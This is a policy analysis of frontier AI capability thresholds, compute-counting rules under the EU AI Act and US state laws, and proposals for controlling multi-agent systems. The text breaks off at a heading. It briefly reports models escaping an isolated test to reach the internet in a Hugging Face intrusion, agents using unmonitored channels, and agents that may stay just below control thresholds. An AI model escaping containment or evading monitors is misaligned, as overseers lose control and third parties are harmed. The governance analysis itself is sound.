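Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and explains how the company checks for them. The 17 April edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

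The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as the public summary that the code requires.

| | What the developer assesses | Margin for later improvements | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The model with suitable scaffolds and extra computing power | Alert thresholds slightly below each critical level | A new frontier model, or a new version with important gains in ability |
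| OpenAI | The model, including its use with tools under some thresholds | Treats one round of testing as a minimum estimate | Each deployment that the framework covers |
| Anthropic | "AI systems", with evidence on each model covered | No number attached to the thresholds | A report every three to six months, or sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| EU code | The model with tools and scaffolds like those in expected use | A safety margin that allows for improvements after testing | Changes that undermine the safety case, such as new tools |

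All four consider what a model can do with added tools and scaffolds, as well as what it can do alone. Google tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model, which is sensible but requires predicting what they will build. It acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on drawing out abilities in cybersecurity and manipulation.

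Some of OpenAI's thresholds cover models combined with tools. Its most serious cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. One of its biological thresholds covers a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment. Under these definitions, a model could cross a threshold with a tool even if it could not do so alone.

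### How much margin to leave

If tools can improve a model after its test, the developer has to apply stronger safeguards before the model reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the model with the best available additions, treating the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and leaving a safety buffer.

Anthropic's early policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the whole threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. It also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". But in an October 2024 review, published in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

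Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. However, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the first technique improves results on several tests by as much as a more than 9-fold increase in training compute would. For a version of the second technique in mathematics, they estimate a gain equivalent to more than 26 times the compute. Either gain, if it applied to a dangerous task, could use up a sixfold buffer in training compute. This is a good argument for including known techniques in the test and saving the buffer for techniques nobody has invented yet.

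Google's alert thresholds are meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold. That makes sense if the first threshold was badly placed, but it makes the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level depend on the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

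OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This approach automatically leaves a wider margin when the evidence is poor, but outsiders can't easily tell how much doubt is enough for OpenAI to treat a threshold as crossed.

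### When a better scaffold requires a new test

Suppose a developer tests a model in January and releases it in February. In April, a customer builds a scaffold that doubles the model's success rate at a dangerous task. The model has not changed, and the developer may not know that the scaffold exists.

A scaffold added by a customer would probably not set off Google's main trigger for assessing a model, because it is not a new version of the model. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After that, it checks new versions that it has trained further, and repeats the full assessment only if the gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google also monitors models after release and may test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer, so it could still respond.

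Anthropic would have to publish its next Risk Report within six months of the last one. These reports cover every publicly deployed model, so they could consider the customer's new scaffold. Releasing a significantly more capable model would trigger an earlier public analysis, but the customer's scaffold is not such a release. For models that Anthropic uses internally, the trigger is a significant increase in certain risks, so a powerful new scaffold inside the company could plausibly count.

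OpenAI measures tracked abilities at each deployment its framework covers, and it may reassess risks after release. It records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A much better scaffold could be one of those conditions, but recording it would help only if OpenAI found out that such a scaffold existed.

The EU code comes closest to covering the April scaffold directly. It asks developers to update their reports when a model's abilities or its use in other systems change enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. Its examples are access to additional tools and more computing power. But the developer must again learn of the change. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers watch how customers use their models, which would reduce the need for large buffers. Developers can do this when customers send requests through the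 developer's own service, but not when customers download the model and run it themselves.

A developer can be wrong about which tools a model has, even during a test. According to CSIS, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began when OpenAI models found a way out of an isolated cybersecurity test and gained internet access. OpenAI had intended to measure what the models could do without the internet.

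## How AI laws add up computing power

AI laws already contain aggregation rules, although none uses a sum of fractions. A developer may train a model in several stages, running thousands of chips for months, and has to add up all the operations to find out whether the model has crossed a training compute threshold. Operations need no conversion to a common scale, so the main choices are which operations to include and what the total should cover. It usually covers a single model, but it can also cover a company or a building.

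| Rule | What it adds | Boundary | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | One model | More than 10²⁵ |
| EU guidelines on modified models | Operations used to modify a model | One company's modification | More than a third of the original training compute |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Operations used to train and fine-tune a model | One model | More than 10²⁶ |
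| The same two state laws | Annual revenue | A company and its affiliates | More than $500 million |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Operations per second that a group of machines could perform | One data centre | 10²⁰ per second |
| US export rules on supercomputers | Operations per second that a system could perform | 41,600 cubic feet | 10¹⁷ per second at 64-bit precision, or twice that at 32-bit |

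### The EU's systemic-risk threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Like the IAEA's A/D ratio, the compute total is a starting point that a regulator can overrule.

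The method of counting comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026.

### Which computation counts

Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes the first large training run, any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains the model on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

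Developers can leave out the computing power used for safety tests, failed experiments and artificial data that is publicly available. They can also leave out research that helps only by teaching their staff how to train models more efficiently.

For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would come to

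6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or 90% of the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed they achieved.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggested requiring both and taking the geometric mean. It also proposed a floor under which developers would not have to track minor operations in detail if these came to less than 20% of the total. The 20% would apply to all the minor operations together, so it would not exempt fifty small items one by one, as the Seveso directive's 2% floor can. The Commission did not include this 20% floor in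 its guidelines.

### Distilled and merged models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Under the guidelines, the student's developer counts the compute used to train the student and, unless the data is public, the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. The developer does not count the compute used to train the teacher, even though the student gains some of the teacher's abilities.

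Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Another company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private data, then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the figures are

training the teacher: 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵

generating the data: 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³

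training the student: 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³

The student's total is 9.2 × 10²³, about 9% of the threshold. With the teacher's training included, it would be 3.7 times the threshold.

The answer probably changes if one company develops both the teacher and the student, because ownership matters here as it did for the warehouse in Rouen. The Commission treats a company's further development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The student would then come under the teacher's existing classification, whatever its own total.

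Merging combines the parameters of several models into one new model, and in this case the Commission does add up the training compute. Merged models often start from the same base, but the Commission does not specify how many times to count the base's compute. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model and 10²⁴ on each of two specialised versions, then merges the versions. The total is 8 × 10²⁴ if the base is counted once, which is below the threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁵ if it is counted twice, which is above it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which seems right because the developer trained the base only once.

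### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else developed. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

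A company that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a limit of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For an original model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this limit is one-fifth of what it would otherwise be.

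Suppose a model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and three unrelated companies modify it in turn. Each uses 20% of the original amount, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

each modification: 0.2, below one third

all three: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, above one third

original plus modifications: 7 × 10²⁴ + 4.2 × 10²⁴ = 1.12 × 10²⁵

The guidelines have no rule for adding the three modifications together. They compare each company's modification with the original model, so none of the three companies meets the one-third test. The finished model has had more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, but no company clearly has the duty to notify the Commission. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that the third company had significantly changed the model, but it would need evidence other than the compute total.

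The law is less clear if a single company makes all three modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not cover this case. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act refers to cumulative computation. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by pausing its training every few weeks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that a company could more simply stop its fine-tuning just below the limit.

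Orrick infers that the original developer stays responsible when a modification falls below the limit, unless the other company sells the model under its own name. But the Act does not require companies to tell the original developer about their modifications, so the developer has to get that information by contract. This is difficult if it has released the model for anyone to download.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third test at present. It chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. The limit treats large and small models alike, but it measures how much someone trained a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

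### Models that run side by side

The guidelines also have no rule for adding up the training compute of separate models that run together in one system. If a developer puts a model into a product, the duties for that model still apply, but the threshold applies to each model separately.

Suppose a company has ten models, each trained from scratch with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a program that sends every question to the most suitable one. Each model is at 0.2 of the threshold, so the company has no systemic-risk duties under the presumption. If it combines the models into a single network, the guidelines say that it should count the compute used to train the existing parameters, which brings the total to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. Similarly, the EPA's program doesn't cover the two gases while they are in connected tanks, but does once the operator mixes them.

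Erben and colleagues would not add up the ten models' training compute in either case. For the single network, they suggest using the largest training compute of any component, though they concede that a developer could hide computation this way. For models kept separate, they argue that a group typically has no abilities beyond those of its members, so a group of models without high-impact capabilities is unlikely to have them either.

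Later experiments make that argument less convincing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, teams of copies of one model usually beat the best of the same number of copies working separately. Adding up training compute would not measure that gain. Ten copies of a model take no more training than one, so a sum over distinct models would count the team once, and a sum over copies would count the same training ten times.

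*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says that current definitions leave it uncertain where a system ends when it integrates several components. For example, a product might call another company's model over the internet for a single step, and a regulator adding up the product's models would have to decide whether to include that company's model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and, according to Davis Polk, also counts later training of an earlier model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the act takes effect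 on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. The result is less clear if a different company does the fine-tuning. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. The second company used less than a third of that amount, so it probably falls outside the definition even though the model's total is above the threshold. The three modifiers in the EU example benefit from a similar gap.

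New York's law does not cover companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on top of them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company could therefore connect several powerful models to a laboratory robot without becoming a frontier developer.

Both states have stricter duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a company has to count its affiliates' revenue too. Two affiliated companies with $300 million each therefore count as having $600 million, so a developer can't avoid the stricter duties by splitting into subsidiaries. Neither state adds up computation across a company this way, so a developer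 could train five models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, or 4.5 × 10²⁶ in total, without having a frontier model.

New York's original text came closer to adding up computation across a whole company. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature replaced the spending test with the revenue test when it brought the law closer to California's.

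The two laws also define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. In California, that harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Twenty unrelated incidents with five deaths each would not meet the definition, although together they would kill 100 people.

### The vetoed California bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt more directly with additions to a model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one version defined "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning a covered model, giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. The final version also counted a copy combined with other software as a "derivative" of a covered model.

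The bill would therefore have made developers of the largest models consider scaffolds and tools. But it would have applied only if a covered model was present. It did not add up the computing power of smaller models that someone combined, so a program that linked ten models below the threshold would have remained outside the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but imposes lighter duties, mostly to publish and report information.

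### Machines in one place

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was one of two American rules that measured hardware instead of models. It required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre that were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

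An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or 29 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A smaller cluster can reach the same total if it runs for longer. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, about a sixth of the reporting threshold. At the same efficiency, those chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about six months.

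In October 2022, the US Commerce Department introduced export rules that restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. The rules defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume corresponds to 400 racks of equipment on 6,400 square feet of floor.

When a definition counts computing power within a fixed volume, the result depends on how tightly the owner packs the machines. If a system has 160 petaflops at 64-bit precision, spread evenly over 83,200 cubic feet, each half has 80 petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet. On a plain reading, the system is not a supercomputer unless it reaches the 32-bit figure. The definition also does not measure performance at 16 bits, the precision developers mostly use to train AI models. The EU avoids that problem by counting operations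 equally at every precision.

Both definitions were based on the assumption that powerful systems need machines close together. This was reasonable because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, but developers have found ways to train models across longer distances. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind also trained a small language model on eight separate groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss in performance.

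Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres. Each site can perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the 2023 order's threshold, but the company can train one model on all 120,000 chips. The order would still have counted the whole training run, because it separately required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Counting each site separately mattered more for finding undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners, which would work better if it also added up the computing power at each owner's sites.

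### Is training compute the right unit?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If that is right, it is a serious challenge to compute thresholds, because a model can be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" in California or New York. Anthropic adds that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have assumed that these laws covered the models.

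The main cause is better training methods. Erben and colleagues point out that increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the state laws would no longer cover it.

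Small amounts of extra training can also have large effects. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original training compute. Under the one-third rule, this fine-tuning would normally count as a minor modification. The total also leaves out computation after release, such as longer reasoning or teams of agents, and tools that can improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute would.

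Regulators keep using training compute mainly because it is practical. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach at present. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A capability test requires a finished model, and by then the developer may be about to release it.

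Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check a model's training compute from records of chip use without learning how the model works. Training compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly exempts small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier work with the same main title, argues that more capable models are riskier partly because more people will use and rely on them.

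These are good arguments for a first filter, provided that a regulator has another way to reach the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP. California's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not covered unless the law changes.

Much of the pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The drafters of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi,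 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Anthropic's figures weaken the case for a threshold of 10²⁶. That threshold would remove many older models from the EU's list, but it would also remove the presumption from some of the newest and most capable ones, which the Commission would then have to designate one by one. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ and removing older models from the list on request would take more paperwork but would be less likely to miss a dangerous model.

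The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

California will review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists some of the criteria, including how complex it is to determine if a model is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on both. A sum that included tools, scaffolds and other companies' models would do much worse, even if it measured the danger better.

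## Proposals for controls on combined AI systems

AI laws mostly apply their thresholds to one model at a time, but several groups of researchers want controls that also cover models working together. Others would rather regulate the company that develops the models, or judge each new release only by the risk it adds. The most detailed plan for controlling combined models comes from Google DeepMind.

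### The patchwork hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes AGI will be a single system that its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general ability may instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

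The argument for controls on combined AI systems starts from the uneven skills of individual models, which can solve hard science problems yet fail at easy tasks. Developers also give agents different tools and scaffolds, which improve each agent at some tasks and often make it worse at others. Cost adds to this variety, because a business has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Standard protocols already let agents find each other and pass on work, so each part of a task can go to the agent that does it best.

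In one example, an agent manages the writing of a financial report. A second agent searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to find trends. Tomašev and colleagues say the group has an ability none of its members has. But one agent with all of these tools could also write the report. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator were much better at financial analysis than single agents with the same tools, but the single agents still succeeded some of the time.

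Single agents have also improved since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The more a single agent can do, the fewer tasks require a network, but the argument from cost still holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, so groups could matter even after single agents become generally capable.

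A network could gain general ability slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice at first, since there would be no single system to test.

### Controls on the network

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of control because they don't expect any one measure to be enough. The first is the design of a market where agents exchange services. Monitored gateways would separate this market from the open internet, and every agent would have an identity linked to a verified legal owner. Agents might have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work. If a group of agents took over much of the computing power, created new agents quickly or suddenly did much better on tests, automatic limits would slow or quarantine the group.

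The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as a reliable way to shut it down. In the third, monitors map which agents work together and look for a stable cluster that is becoming unusually capable. The fourth consists of outside rules on liability, insurance and concentrations of power.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the exact triggers to be hidden and changed over time. This would make splitting harder, but it would be difficult to write into law because companies normally need to know in advance which rules apply to them.

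The main weakness is that these controls cover only the agents inside the market. Someone who copies text from one model to another, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, would have no reason to join. Agents may also communicate through unmonitored channels, as they did in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers might not keep up with the volume of decisions, and that anyone who captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards. Many of the measures still need development.

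*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler limit, on the number of agents. In its theoretical model, the population of collaborating agents grows rapidly once it passes a critical size. That size falls as each agent becomes more capable or gains more from collaboration, much as a chain reaction needs fewer lumps of uranium when they are closer together. The paper recommends that AI companies re-estimate the critical size for every generation of models and keep their deployments below it. But if two companies each ran 60% of the critical number and their agents could work together, both would comply even though the total was 1.2 times the limit.

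### Dangerous group capabilities

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for looking at groups of AI systems. It describes three narrow systems: one plans research, one predicts the properties of molecules and one works out how to make new chemicals. Each has limited uses, but together they could repeatedly design, test and improve a dangerous compound. A group could also behave as if it had a goal that nobody gave its members. For example, moderation bots on a social network might gradually shift users' political views, although each bot's only task was to filter posts or increase engagement.

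Hammond and colleagues call this discussion "quite speculative". In February 2025 they knew of no group of advanced agents whose collective behaviour posed an obvious risk. The Hugging Face intrusion now looks like an example, but a single agent might also have broken in, so it is less clear that the group could do something a single agent could not.

Their recommendations include testing groups of agents, documenting which AI systems depend on each other, and possibly restricting some groups. They leave open what the restrictions should be and whether they would be feasible.

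Liability is another option, but even with one agent, it may be unclear who is responsible for a harm that neither the developer nor the user could have expected. With several agents, a court would also have to divide the responsibility. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could help, because it lets a victim claim the full amount from any responsible party. This would give each company a reason to find out what its product was connected to, though it could also make a company pay for harm caused mostly by someone else's product.

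According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), EU law also has no legal instrument that requires a standard list of risks for systems made of several AI components, even though components that each comply with the rules can behave unsafely together.

### Testing new releases with existing models

Jones and colleagues want developers to test a new model in combination with models that are already available, and to keep testing it after release, because every later model creates new combinations. A model that passed its tests could later form a dangerous pair with a newer model, even if it has not changed.

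Hammond and colleagues point out that developers may need to cooperate on such tests but may not want to reveal commercial secrets. They suggest that governments could help, for example through AI safety institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have already worked together on alignment evaluations. Cooperation isn't always necessary, because a developer can test its unreleased model with any downloadable model without asking permission. Jones and colleagues' most successful pairs all included a downloadable model.

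Deciding what to do with a bad result is harder. In the vulnerable-code test, Claude 3 Opus wrote only harmless programs, and another model added the flaws. Anthropic could not have prevented this by making Claude refuse such requests without also refusing ordinary programmers. It could have delayed the release, limited access or watched for suspicious patterns of use. Jones and colleagues accept that the benefits of some abilities will outweigh the danger, so a bad result would not automatically block a release.

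*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully, is especially difficult when several agents interact. A good red-teaming result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a group of interacting agents than for a single model.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company the main unit of regulation. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to manage the risks of all its activities, including risks from interactions between its models.

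Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of two models that are dangerous only together. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous non-public data about biological threats, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. A law that covered only the first model could leave the danger unaddressed, while a law that covered the company would apply to both models. They also doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

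Their approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A company could be required to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It could also be required to report any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether it called the change a new model, a new scaffold or a new combination.

A company might try to avoid the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as the tests of common control in banking do. They add that only a few firms could be at the frontier, so an attempt to split one would be obvious. This is a better defence against splitting than most chemical and radiation rules have, but it covers only splitting within a company.

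The approach is weaker when a combination includes models from different companies. Claude 3 Opus came from Anthropic and Llama 2 70B from Meta, so neither company's own activities included the pair. The law would have to require each company to consider the other's models, which would bring back release testing. A small firm that built a dangerous scaffold around other companies' models would also fall below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

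American law is moving partly in this direction, because California and New York reserve their strictest duties for frontier developers with large revenues. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, match California's language. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body might be able to organise tests across companies, which no single company can require of its competitors.

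### Judging only the added risk

A model's added or "marginal" risk is how much it increases risk compared with some baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call it generally sensible. If people can already cause the same harm with another model, delaying a new one protects nobody and leaves its users worse off.

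Choosing a baseline for marginal risk is difficult. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. With the second baseline, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

The vulnerable-code results can illustrate this, although Jones and colleagues did not make the calculation. The best of their weak models succeeded 25% of the time alone. Suppose Anthropic had released Haiku, then Sonnet, then Opus, and no release could raise the best available score by more than 20 points. Haiku's best pair scored 42%, an increase of 17 points. Sonnet's best pair scored 40%, so it would have added nothing. Opus's best pair scored 50%, an increase of 8 points. All three releases would have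 passed, although together they doubled the best score. Opus would have failed if the limit applied to the total increase from the original 25%, because that increase was 25 points.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this gradual increase to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, especially for models that anyone can download. The problem gets worse if a company can use its competitors to justify weaker safeguards. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports that some companies' safety policies allow this if a competitor has released a similar model with weak safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies might all behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

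The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so the risk added by any one of them should be about a tenth to a third of the total. The estimate is rough, but it counters the idea that one company's contribution is too small to matter.

Added risk can still be a useful measure for combinations if the baseline stays fixed and the test includes other models. Jones and colleagues note that even a perfectly aligned model could add a large amount of risk. Opus, which never succeeded alone, is an example.

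### Objections to counting combinations

If there are too many combinations to test, a developer can begin with a new model's most likely partners. A hundred models can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even without tools, but one new release adds only 100 pairs. In the vulnerable-code test, every pair that scored above 11% included one of the three most capable weak models. Testing each Claude model with only those three would have found all the large increases with 9 pairs instead of 15.

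Developers can also automate the search for harmful combinations. *X-AgentRed* (2026) used 30 simulated online services with 914 tools, which can form about 417,000 pairs. An AI model generated 250 scenarios for each of four agents, rather than trying every pair, and used feedback from running them to guide the search. This method can find dangerous combinations but can't rule out others.

Developers also object that they cannot control what others release. This is true, and they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But if a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change its safeguards or restrict access when another system appears that would be dangerous in combination with it. The lack of control is therefore a reason to be more cautious before releasing a downloadable model and to keep testing models that run on the developer's servers.

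The third objection is that most combinations are harmless. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, agree that most products built on leading models do not advance what AI can do. They doubt that requiring frontier safety measures from every company that makes such products would be useful or feasible. They would focus on systems significantly more capable than the model inside them, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. One example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code and found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues admit that such systems are hard to pick out among so many products.

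Goemans and colleagues want controls on systems to supplement those on models. They also discuss the objection that regulators should concentrate on the underlying model because it still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known scaffolds did use leading models, but as cheaper models improve, more people can build a dangerous system without a leading model.

### Three possible triggers

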